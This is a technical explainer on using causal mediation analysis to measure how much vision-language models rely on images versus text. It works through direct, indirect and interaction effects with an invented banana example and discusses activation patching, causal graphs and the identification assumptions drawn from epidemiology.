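# Causal mediation analysis of image and text reliance in multimodal models

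## How image and text reach an answer, and what direct and indirect effects are

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes an answer. Given a photograph of green bananas and the question "What colour are the bananas?", it may answer "yellow". The word "bananas" is enough to produce that answer, since most bananas in the training data are yellow, and the photograph may have contributed nothing. If the bananas in the photograph are ripe, "yellow" is correct whether it came from the picture or the word, so accuracy does not show which one the model used. Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for tracing how the model reached its answer. A researcher changes one input or internal state, runs the model again, and measures how much the answer changes and by what route. The methods apply to any multimodal model, meaning one that takes more than one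 kind of input (each kind is a modality), but images and text are the usual case.

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses the banana question to explain a problem in visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. On an early dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a ..." was right about 90% of the time. A model can learn such regularities and ignore the image. The answer it then tends to give from the text alone is its language prior.

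The example now overstates the problem for colour. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, 2026) showed five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked for the colour in the picture. The models answered correctly in 86% to 96% of cases. When they were asked instead what colour a strawberry usually is, while shown a blue one, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they mostly reported the colour in the picture.

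Priors still override images in other settings and in larger models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, made images that contradict the usual answer, such as a three-legged peacock, a diamond-shaped stop sign or an animal in the wrong colour. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 percentage points on these images (18.9 on the colour questions) but by only 2.9 on ordinary images. The worked examples contain no information about the new image, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already read the image and that a learned expectation had overridden it.

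A stereotyped answer can also come from the image. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models on counting parts of familiar things. Accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears, and 77% of the errors on the altered images gave the usual number. Replacing the subject's name in the question ("parrot" became "animal") changed almost nothing, so the model probably recognises the parrot in the picture and gives the usual number for parrots. It could also answer "yellow" because it recognises the curved fruit in the photograph. Counting wrong answers therefore cannot distinguish errors caused by the text from errors caused by the image.

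### From pixels and words to a score

Multimodal models commonly combine an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the length that the language model works with. The question is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The language model receives all the vectors in a single row, usually with the image vectors first, and applies the same operations to both kinds.

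The row passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, weighted by what the positions contain, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both add their output to the vector already at that position, so each position accumulates information through the layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits are then converted to probabilities. If the logit of "yellow" exceeds that of "green" by d, "yellow" is e^d times as probable. Lietzow and colleagues make their internal interventions at the final position because the answer comes from there.

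The order of the inputs matters because each position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. When the image comes first, the vectors at the image positions are the same whatever the question is, so computation can depend on both inputs only from the question's positions onward. PaliGemma, one of the model families in the study by Lietzow and colleagues, is an exception because its image positions can also use information from the question. Fusion is computation whose result depends on the content of both inputs together, not only on each separately.

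This design allows the model to answer a given question without fusing image and text. Attention can put almost no weight on the image positions, and the model can produce "yellow" at the final position from the question's tokens alone. The text therefore has at least two routes to the answer, one through fused information and one that bypasses it. Both routes run through the same layers and often the same vectors, so measuring them separately requires specifying which internal states count as the fused information.

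### Interventions, reference inputs and mediators

An intervention means setting an input or an internal state to a chosen value and rerunning the model. Comparing answers to questions about bananas with answers to other questions would not separate the effect of the question from that of the image, since the images differ as well.

Every effect is a comparison with a starting point, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the reference value (Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*). Most of this literature follows his definitions. For a vision-language model, the starting point is a reference input, meaning the image or text that stands in for "not given" or "different". *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses about the simplest version, running the same question once with the image and once without. Even without an image, though, a model may answer as if it had one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports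 frontier models that confidently supplied number plates and expiry dates from images that did not exist.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin. In the banana case, the cause is the question, the outcome is the score of an answer, and the mediator is the fused image-text information, which Niu and colleagues label K.

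The actual value of the cause is x, and its reference value is x₀. The potential outcome Y(x, m) is the output that the model would produce if an experimenter set the cause to x and the mediator to m, whether or not that combination occurs in an ordinary run. M(x) is the value that the mediator takes when the cause is x and the experimenter does not set the mediator, so an ordinary run yields Y(x, M(x)).

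In Y(x, M(x₀)), the cause has its actual value, x, but the mediator has the value it would have under the reference, x₀. For the patient, this means taking the drug along with however much aspirin they would have taken without it. This combination doesn't ordinarily occur in the patient or in a run of a model, but an experimenter can create it in a model by running the model on x₀, storing the mediator's value, then running the model on x and overwriting the mediator with the stored value. Copying an internal state from one run into another in this way is called activation patching.

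### The effects

With this notation, each effect is a difference between two potential outcomes.

| Effect | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) | The cause goes from its reference to its actual value and everything downstream responds. |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(x, m) − Y(x₀, m) | The cause changes while the experimenter holds the mediator at one fixed value m. |
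| Natural direct effect | Y(x, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) | The cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it has under the reference. |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(x₀, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) | Only the mediator moves to its actual value; the cause stays at the reference. |
| Total indirect effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x₀)) | The mediator moves while the cause is already at its actual value. |
| Total direct effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x)) | The cause changes while the mediator already has its actual value. |

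The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at the patient's untreated level, which is none, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. If the patient instead gets aspirin in both conditions, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. The controlled effect is suited to evaluating a policy that fixes the mediator, here aspirin, at some level for everyone. The natural effect is closer to attribution, since it measures how much of the drug's effect would remain if the drug no longer changed the patient's aspirin use.

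There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect path, but the direct path has no variable that could be held constant to block it. Pearl instead keeps the cause at its reference value and changes only the mediator, setting it to the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

Direct and indirect effects come in two versions each because the change from (x₀, M(x₀)) to (x, M(x)) can be made in two orders. Changing the cause first gives the natural direct effect, and then changing the mediator gives the total indirect effect. Changing the mediator first gives the pure indirect effect, and then changing the cause gives the total direct effect. Either pair adds up to the total effect. The two orders give the same direct and indirect effects only if the cause and the mediator do not modify each other's influence on the outcome.

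All the formulas apply to a single case, here one image with one question. Averaging over a dataset gives an average effect, which can be near zero if large positive effects on some questions cancel out large negative effects on others.

### The bananas in numbers

Suppose every run uses the same photograph of green bananas. The experimenter either asks the question or withholds it, and separately sets K to the value it has with or without the question. The output is the change in the logit of "yellow" from the run with no question and K at its no-question value. The numbers are invented.

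| | K as if the question were withheld | K as if the question were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Question withheld | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question asked | 2 | −1 |

Only two of these cells are ordinary runs: the 0, with no question, and the −1, with the question asked in the normal way. The other two need patching. The effects follow by subtraction:

- total effect: −1 − 0 = −1
- natural direct effect: 2 − 0 = 2
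- total indirect effect: −1 − 2 = −3
- pure indirect effect: 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
- total direct effect: −1 − 0.5 = −1.5

The question raises the score of "yellow" by 2 along the route that bypasses K. Against a rival answer whose score stays the same, that multiplies the odds of "yellow" by e², about 7.4. The fused information then lowers the score by 3, which divides the odds by about 20. These two large effects mostly cancel, so asking the question lowers the score by only 1 in total. Someone who compared only the two ordinary runs would see just this total, and might conclude that the model has little or no language prior. If K were damaged, or if the photograph were too blurred for fusion to extract a colour, the push towards "yellow" could well show up in the answer.

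A standard example of such cancelling comes from medicine. A birth-control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancies, which also raise the risk. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) considers the case where the two effects cancel exactly. Any reasonable measure of the total effect is then zero, even though the pill affects the risk through both paths.

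The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect of the banana question add up to 2.5, while the total effect is −1. The missing −3.5 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect left over after adding the separate ones:

Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x)) + Y(x₀, M(x₀)) = −1 − 2 − 0.5 + 0 = −3.5

This gives an identity that holds for any numbers, by algebra alone:

total effect = natural direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

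Here the total effect is 2 + 0.5 − 3.5 = −1. The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction (0.5 − 3.5 = −3), and the total direct effect is the natural direct effect plus the interaction (2 − 3.5 = −1.5). The two versions of each effect differ only in whether they include the interaction, so they are equal when it is zero. Choosing between them means deciding which route the interaction belongs to.

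Negative interactions of this sort also occur in medicine. In *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024) describe two treatments for a chronic inflammatory nerve disease: immunoglobulin infusions and plasmapheresis, which filters the blood plasma. Each treatment helps by itself, but together they help less because the filtering removes the immunoglobulin. Similarly, in the banana example, the question's direct route and K each raise the score of "yellow" when acting alone, but together they lower it.

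The entire effect can also come from interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, even though the patient recovers. A model that answered correctly only when it had both the question's direct route and the fused information would show the same pattern, and an experimenter who reported just those two effects would have to conclude that neither route matters.

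The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. If "green" is the only other possible answer and its logit stays at 0, the four outputs in the table (reading along the rows) correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.62, 0.88 and 0.27 for "yellow". The interaction in probability is still negative, at about −0.73, but effects that add in logits generally don't add in probabilities.

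The −3.5 is the interaction between the question's direct route and K. The interaction between image and text is a separate quantity, which this experiment can't measure because the photograph never changed. A state K that ignored the photograph and always worked against "yellow" would have produced the same table. To find out whether the −3 reflects the green of these bananas, the experimenter has to change the image as well, for instance to one of ripe bananas, and see whether the effect against "yellow" disappears.

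Niu and colleagues also measure the question's direct effect slightly differently. They withhold the image along with the fused information, so the model has only text to go on. The 2 in the banana table comes from a model that still receives the photograph, with its fused information held at the no-question value. The two measurements will differ if the image has its own route to the answer and that route interacts with the question's.

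### Four components instead of three

The controlled direct effect has played no part in the identity so far. In the banana table it is 2 if K stays at its no-question value and −1.5 if K stays at its question value, so even the sign depends on where the experimenter fixes the mediator. A decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, restate in potential-outcome notation, connects it to the rest. It splits the natural direct effect in two:

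total effect = controlled direct effect + reference interaction + mediated interaction + pure indirect effect

The mediated interaction is the −3.5 from before. It arises only if the cause changes the mediator and the two modify each other's influence. The reference interaction is the amount by which the direct effect changes when the mediator goes from the experimenter's fixed value m to the value it naturally has under the reference. Hilkens and colleagues explain that, of the four components, the controlled direct effect involves neither mediation nor interaction, the reference interaction involves only interaction, the mediated interaction involves both, and the pure indirect effect involves only mediation.

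In the same example, suppose the experimenter fixes K at a vector of zeros, and the score of "yellow" is then 1.5 with the question and 0.1 without it. The controlled direct effect is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The natural direct effect was 2, so the reference interaction is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, and the four components sum to 1.4 + 0.6 − 3.5 + 0.5 = −1. A different fixed value would change how the natural direct effect is split between the first two components, but it would not change the last two. If the experimenter fixes K at its natural no-question value, the reference interaction is zero and the decomposition reduces to the three-part identity.

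### Where the concepts come from, and a clash of names

James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the two-step splits in epidemiology in 1992. In 2001, Pearl restated the definitions for causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. He also showed that indirect effects have a usable meaning in nonlinear systems, which his own book had denied a year earlier. VanderWeele later separated out the interaction, first in a three-part decomposition and then in the four-part one. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the approach to language models, with single neurons and attention heads (parallel units within a layer that gather information from other positions in the input) as mediators. In the same year, Niu and colleagues applied it to questions about images. Robins and Greenland had pointed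 out that measuring a natural direct effect would require testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is seldom feasible. Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, which removes that obstacle but not every assumption behind the estimates.

Effect sizes from different papers are often not comparable because the papers use different scales. Vig and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to about 13.1. They divide the second ratio by the first and subtract 1, which gives a total effect of about 92.6. The same change is about 4.5 when measured as a difference in the log-odds of "he" versus "she", which is the scale closest to the one in the banana table.

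Papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl defines it with the cause held at its reference value, and Vig and colleagues and Niu and colleagues follow him. In the banana example, this effect is 0.5, which suggests that the fused information slightly favours "yellow". Gao and colleagues hold the cause at its actual value, which gives −3 from the same four outputs and suggests that the fused information strongly opposes "yellow". By Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus his indirect effect for the reverse change, from x back to x₀. In the example, the reverse indirect effect is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the total effect is 2 − 3 = −1. Gao and colleagues' natural indirect effect is therefore Pearl's for the reverse change, with the sign flipped.

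From here on, "pure indirect effect" means the indirect effect with the cause at its reference value, and "total indirect effect" means the indirect effect with the cause at its actual value, even where a source uses different names. "Natural direct effect" has the meaning Pearl gave it, which Gao and colleagues also use. Epidemiologists also call it the pure direct effect.

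## Drawing the causal graph and choosing the effect to estimate

An effect is direct only in relation to a chosen mediator. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, point out that if the mediator had to include every variable between cause and outcome, the direct effect would always be zero. In a transformer, the stack of attention and feed-forward layers that makes up most language models, the question can affect the answer only through the layers, so a mediator that included all their states would leave no direct effect. The direct effect can be nonzero only if the mediator leaves out some of these states, and the causal graph shows which states it includes.

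An arrow in the graph means that one variable may affect another directly, rather than only through other variables in the graph, though the effect may be tiny or zero. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules out that direct effect before anyone has measured it. Researchers use four main graphs for vision-language models. Below, V is the image, Q the question, K the fused information and A the answer.

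### Image and question are joint causes

The question cannot mediate the image's effect. Didelez and colleagues require a mediator to be affected by the cause, and swapping the photograph does not change the words of the question. The image likewise cannot mediate the question's effect, because rewording the question does not change the photograph.

An experimenter who treated the question as the mediator M would find that the total indirect effect, Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x₀)), is zero, because M(x) and M(x₀) are the same question. The whole effect of the image would count as direct, both in a model that fuses image and text and in one that ignores the question. The image may have a large effect under one question and none under another, but this would be an interaction between image and question rather than mediation.

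Text that the model writes itself can be a mediator. If a model first describes the photograph and then answers from its description, the description depends on the photograph and affects the answer. Images and questions are correlated in most datasets because annotators write questions about the pictures in front of them. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) adds the annotator's experience to its graph as an unobserved variable that influences both the questions and the recorded answers. This helps explain how a model acquires its priors in training, but an experimenter who sets both inputs removes the correlation between images and questions from the experiment.

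### Graphs with a fused node

Niu and colleagues' graph has five arrows: V → K, Q → K, K → A, Q → A and V → A. *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same graph to study hallucination and treats the two arrows that bypass fusion as unwanted shortcuts. A direct effect in this graph is one that bypasses fusion. The question's direct effect is the language prior. The image has a direct effect if, for example, the model names the most prominent object regardless of the question. Vosoughi and colleagues describe such errors in Niu and colleagues' model, which sometimes named an object when the question called for a number or a yes or no.

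That model has separate branches for the question, the image and the two together, so an experimenter can replace the score from any one of them. An ordinary transformer has no component that corresponds to K. The vectors that hold fused information also carry the question itself, so overwriting them with values from a run without the question would remove the question's own contribution along with the fusion. For a transformer, this graph is therefore an idealisation that defines a quantity of interest but does not provide an intervention to isolate it.

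K depends on both inputs, so its reference value k\* is the one it takes when both are withheld. With v\* and q\* for the withheld image and question, Niu and colleagues define the question's natural direct effect as

Y(q, v\*, k\*) − Y(q\*, v\*, k\*)

The image is absent from both terms because the aim is to measure what the text does alone.

This definition also makes the effect easier to measure. If fusion needs both inputs, withholding the image sets K to k\* for any question. The first term then comes from an ordinary run on the question without an image, which any transformer that accepts text alone can perform. Niu and colleagues build the requirement for both inputs into their model by giving K a constant value whenever either is missing. The requirement can fail when a blank picture replaces the missing image, since a grey rectangle may lead a model to answer "grey" to a question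 about colour.

The remainder after subtracting the direct effect also depends on whether the image is kept or removed, so researchers have to report which they chose. Vosoughi and colleagues give two formulas for this remainder. One compares the full run with a run that lacks only the fused information. The other, which they use to select answers, compares the full run with one that lacks both the fused information and the image. Suppose the question adds 2 to the score of "yellow", the image adds 1 and the fused information adds −4, with no interactions. The full run scores −1. Without the fused information the score is 3, so the first formula gives −4. Without the image as well, the score is 2, so the second gives −3. The results differ because the first formula subtracts the direct effects of both inputs, while the second subtracts only the question's and leaves the image's in the remainder.

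Some researchers drop the arrow V → A. Niu and colleagues show that two earlier methods for reducing language bias, RUBi and Learned-Mixin, fit this simpler graph, since they have a question-only branch but no image-only branch. Without the arrow, the image's entire effect on the answer counts as fusion. A model that recognised a parrot and gave the usual number for parrots regardless of the question would appear to have combined the image and the question.

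The choice to include or omit the arrow has to be based on how the model is built, because accuracy is little help in choosing between the two graphs. Niu and colleagues trained three base models, each with two ways of merging the branches, under both graphs. They tested them on data whose answer frequencies differ from those in training. In all six comparisons, accuracy under the two graphs differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and neither graph was consistently better.

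### Two inputs and an output

The simplest of the four graphs, and the one that assumes the least, has only the arrows V → A and Q → A. It has no mediator, so the two arrows cover everything that happens inside the model, and direct effects can't be distinguished from indirect ones. A researcher can estimate the total effect of each input, with the other held fixed, and the interaction between them. This requires only control over the inputs and some measure of the output, so it also works for commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible.

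*Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about where one object was relative to another, given a picture and a written note. The picture and the note could each support the relation in the question, support the opposite one or be neutral, which gave nine combinations for each of 200 scenes. The image's effect is the change in the score for "yes" relative to "no" when the picture goes from the opposite relation to the supporting one and the note stays the same.

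The results show why even a total effect needs a stated reference. Picture and note agreed in 1,510 of the correct answers. In 682 of these, the picture gave the answer no more support than the stronger of two controls, one with no image and one with a blank image. Yet reversing the relation in the picture moved the score in the expected direction in 91% of the 682 cases and changed the answer in 32%. The note already contained the answer, so removing the picture made little difference, but a contradictory picture still had an effect. Qwen and InternVL account for 636 of the 682 cases, so the pooled percentages mostly describe those two models. Liu and colleagues present these results as a measure of behaviour that does not identify an internal path.

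### Token positions and layers

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) explains that a neural network's own computation can also serve as the causal graph, with every component a possible mediator. The full graph is too large to interpret, so researchers group components into bigger nodes, such as a layer's output, a set of attention heads or a direction in activation space. Unlike K, these nodes exist in the model, and an experimenter can overwrite them.

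The architecture and the prompt determine the arrows in the graph. If the image comes first, arrows usually run only from its positions to the question's positions. But image tokens can draw on text that precedes them, as *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) notes. Moving part of the text in front of the image adds arrows from that text to the image, so each graph holds for only one prompt layout.

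Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, divide the positions into image positions, question positions and the final position. They call a pathway "direct" if the final position takes visual information straight from the image positions, and "text-mediated" if the information first moves to the question positions. This differs from the meaning of "direct" in the fused-node graph, because the final position also receives information from the question and can combine the two inputs itself. A model could therefore send all its visual information along the direct pathway and still fuse it completely with the text.

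The vectors at the positions of the question's words can mediate the image's effect because they depend on the image, even though the question itself does not. Salazar and colleagues run the same question with two different images and copy those vectors from one run into the other. The question is the same in both runs, so the copied vectors differ from the originals only because of the image. This avoids the problem with K, where overwriting the fused information would also remove the question.

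An experimenter can also delete an arrow by blocking attention from one group of positions to another. Salazar and colleagues warn that a model may then switch to its other pathway, in which case the experiment shows what the model can do rather than what it normally does.

### Modality priors as confounders

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them vary together even if neither affects the other. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use this idea in a method called CausalMM. In their graph, a modality prior, meaning knowledge stored in the weights of the image encoder or the language model, affects both the attention pattern and the output. The path from attention back to the prior and on to the output is a back-door path. To remove its influence they invoke back-door adjustment,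 where a is the attention pattern, m the prior and o the output:

P(o | do(a)) = Σₘ P(o | a, m) P(m)

The left side is the probability of the output when an experimenter sets the attention to a. The right side averages the probability of the output given attention a and each value of the prior, weighting each value by how common it is.

The formula is correct but unnecessary for a single trained model. The model's trained weights are fixed, so the prior has only one value and the sum has only one term. Overwriting the attention also removes the arrow from the prior to the attention. Adjustment would matter in a study that compared many models and let their attention vary naturally. In practice, CausalMM replaces the attention weights, for example with random or uniform ones, and runs the model again. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the original and altered logits to the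 original logits. The difference measures the effect of the normal attention pattern relative to the replacement, with the inputs and the model's trained weights fixed.

Zhou and colleagues' graph also has no arrow from the image tokens to the language model's attention, although it has arrows to that attention from the text tokens and the language prior. In a transformer, attention weights depend on the content of all the positions involved, including image positions, so the graph omits one of the places where fusion could happen.

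CausalMM raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.5% to 88.9% on the easiest of three sets of yes/no questions about whether an object was in a COCO photograph. OPERA, which changes how the model selects words and uses no causal graph, reached 89.2% on the same questions, although CausalMM did better on the two harder sets. Such gains show that a correction is useful, but they don't confirm that the causal graph behind it is correct.

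*ViD* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias, uses attention masks to block the back-door paths from an unobserved confounder without having to measure the confounder or average over it.

### Matching the question to an effect

It makes sense to settle the question first and then draw the simplest graph in which the corresponding effect exists.

| Question | Effect | Simplest graph | Runs to compare |
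|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the image at all? | Total effect of the image | Two inputs and an output | Actual and reference image, with the same question |
| Would the text alone give the answer? | Natural direct effect of the question, with the image absent | Fused node | With and without the question, both times without the image |
| How much of the image's effect passes through these activations? | Indirect effect of the image, pure or total | Token positions and layers | An ordinary run, and the same run with the activations copied from a run on the other image |
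| Does the joint effect exceed the separate ones? | Interaction between image and text | Two inputs and an output | Both inputs, image only, text only, neither |

For the text-alone question, the researcher also needs to check how the answers rank, because the question's text may raise the score of "yellow" by 2 and still leave another answer with a higher score.

Copying activations from the reference run into the run on the actual image measures the total indirect effect, while copying them in the opposite direction measures the pure indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues define the "indirect effect" in the first way, keeping the input the same and changing the component. Everything the image contributes has to pass through the vectors at all positions of any given layer of the language model. Copying all of a layer's vectors therefore carries the entire effect, so a result of 100% for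 a complete layer does not help identify the route.

### Checking a published natural direct effect

Papers sometimes use the name "natural direct effect" for a different quantity. Readers can check whether the mediator keeps its reference value in both terms of the subtraction, as a natural direct effect requires. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) gives this requirement as the reason the natural direct effect excludes any change that the treatment causes in the mediator. If the mediator instead responds to the input present in each term, the quantity is a total effect.

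Li and colleagues call their image effect a natural direct effect, but it fails this test. Their formula subtracts the output for an altered image from the output for the original and recomputes the fused information each time, so it gives the total effect of the image at a fixed text. Confusing the two effects can reverse a conclusion. In the example above, the question adds 2 to the score of "yellow", the image adds 1 and the fused information K adds −4, so the question's natural direct effect is 2. If the image stays in both runs and K is recomputed, the full run scores −1 and the run without the question scores 1, a difference of −2. A reader who took the −2 for a direct effect would wrongly conclude that the language prior lowers the score of "yellow".

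A mediator can also have the same value in both terms without that value being its natural reference. For example, setting the activations to zero in both runs gives a controlled direct effect. Niu and colleagues' definition passes the test, since K equals k\* in both terms, but only because they stipulate what k\* is. Their networks cannot process a missing input, so a learned constant replaces the value K would have had. Someone who rejected that stipulation would have to call the same number a controlled direct effect.

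## Checking which assumptions hold

Ordinary observations never include the term Y(x, M(x₀)), so a natural direct effect may be impossible to measure even when it is defined. Epidemiologists therefore state conditions under which they can calculate the average of this term from data on people. Researchers need fewer of these conditions when they study a network they can run.

### Conditions for a study of people

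The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives four conditions. Each has to hold among people who share the same measured background, such as age and sex:

- No unmeasured variable affects both the cause and the outcome.
- No unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome.
- No unmeasured variable affects both the cause and the mediator.
- Cross-world independence: Y(x, m), the outcome a person would have with the cause at x and the mediator at m, is statistically independent of M(x₀), the mediator value that person would have under the reference.

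In Pearl's example of a drug and aspirin, assigning the drug at random rules out common causes of the drug and recovery, and of the drug and aspirin use. It does not rule out common causes of aspirin use and recovery. For example, sicker patients may take more aspirin and also recover more slowly. As Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, a randomised trial does not randomise the mediator. Assigning the aspirin at random too would solve this problem but would not ensure cross-world independence.

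### Why no experiment on people can test cross-world independence

In the drug example, cross-world independence means that knowing how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug doesn't help predict how well the drug would work for that patient at a given dose of aspirin. It is called "cross-world" because it relates two situations that can't both happen, one without the drug and one with it.

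Suppose that nobody recovers without the drug. On the drug, half the patients recover only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they don't. Half the patients would take aspirin if untreated, and the drug's natural direct effect on the recovery rate depends on which patients these are. If they are the ones who need aspirin for the drug to work, everyone recovers on the drug with aspirin held at its untreated level, and the effect is 1. If they are the ones for whom aspirin stops the drug from working, nobody recovers and the effect is 0. If whether patients would take aspirin untreated is unrelated to how aspirin affects their recovery on the drug, the effect is 0.5. Trials that assign both drug and aspirin at random would give the same recovery rates in all three cases.

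To distinguish these populations, a researcher would have to test the same patients with and without the drug, which is seldom feasible. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that everything would also have to return to its earlier state between the two conditions, as in a crossover trial without carryover effects.

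Andrews and Didelez show that cross-world independence can fail even when there are no intermediate confounders, which are variables that the cause affects and that affect both the mediator and the outcome. Researchers often defend the assumption by ruling out such variables. In Andrews and Didelez's example, knee replacement affects quality of life partly through walking speed. A hypothetical gene damages natural knees, which slows walking, and also worsens surgical scars, which lowers quality of life. The gene doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either condition, because patients without surgery have no scar and the gene cannot harm an artificial knee. But it still connects the speed a patient would have without surgery to the quality of life the same patient would have after it, so cross-world independence fails.

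Without the assumption, the data still restrict the effect to a range. In the invented drug example, the bounds that Andrews and Didelez give for yes/no variables are 0 and 1, so the data rule out only a harmful direct effect.

### The mediation formula

If all four conditions hold, the average of the unobservable term follows from observable quantities. With c for a person's measured background, the mediation formula is

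E[Y(x, M(x₀))] = Σ_c Σₘ E[Y | x, m, c] P(m | x₀, c) P(c)

E[Y | x, m, c] is the average outcome among people with the actual cause, mediator value m and background c. The formula weights this average by how common m is among people with background c and the reference cause, then averages over backgrounds.

The derivation first groups people by M(x₀). Cross-world independence makes the average of Y(x, m) in each group equal to its average among everyone with the same background. The three no-confounding conditions then allow observed averages and frequencies to replace the hypothetical ones. In the drug example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for all three populations, which is correct only for the population where the traits are unrelated.

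Subtracting the average outcome under the reference gives the natural direct effect. Pearl describes this effect as an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by the mediator's distribution under the reference.

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, show when such an average can be written without any cross-world quantity. In one example, a vaccine may affect the risk of heart inflammation directly and by preventing an infection that can also cause it. They introduce a susceptibility marker, a trait people have before vaccination. People with the marker always become infected if unvaccinated, and people without it never become infected. The marker then equals M(x₀), so the natural direct effect is a mixture of two controlled effects: the vaccine's effect with infection present, among people with the marker, and its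 effect with infection absent, among people without it. This replaces one strong assumption with another, that such a marker exists, and Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that it does in most settings.

### What changes for a network that can be rerun

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a neural network as a deterministic causal model, in which a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine one set of activations and outputs. Activation patching can therefore serve as the crossover trial that is rarely possible with people, since the weights stay the same and a fresh run retains nothing from the previous one. The researcher computes Y(x, M(x₀)) for each image and question, and so does not need to assume how the outcome under x and the mediator under x₀ are related across a population.

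Intermediate confounders are also not an obstacle in a network. The early layers of a transformer affect both the state that the researcher overwrites and later computation that bypasses it. In a study of people, a variable in that position would generally prevent identification even if the researchers had measured it. In a network, the early layers take their values under x, and their effect through other routes counts as part of the direct effect.

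The table includes two further conditions from Nabi and Benkeser's list, consistency and positivity.

| Condition | Study of people | Network with accessible activations |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding of the cause with the mediator or the outcome | Random assignment of the cause ensures it | Holds, because the researcher sets the input |
| No confounding of mediator and outcome | Requires random assignment of the mediator, or measurement of every confounder | Holds, because the researcher overwrites the mediator |
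| Cross-world independence | No experiment can ensure it | Not needed for the effect on a given input |
| Positivity: every needed combination of cause and mediator occurs | Depends on the data | The researcher can create any combination, but the model may not handle it meaningfully |
| Consistency: setting a variable to a value means one definite thing | Depends on the treatment | Depends on how precisely the researcher specifies the intervention |

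These advantages come from intervening, so a researcher who only records activations and fits a statistical model to them again needs the population conditions to hold. If the mediator is a whole vector of activations, the conditions must hold for the full vector, as *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) notes.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias, estimated indirect effects statistically and also measured the effects of replacing activations. The statistical estimates of the natural indirect effect were near zero, but the replacement effects differed. The paper's interpretation is that the model can represent gender information without using it. But the paper's formula for the replacement effect is the average total indirect effect, so the discrepancy could also mean that the assumptions behind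 the statistical estimates failed.

### What can still go wrong

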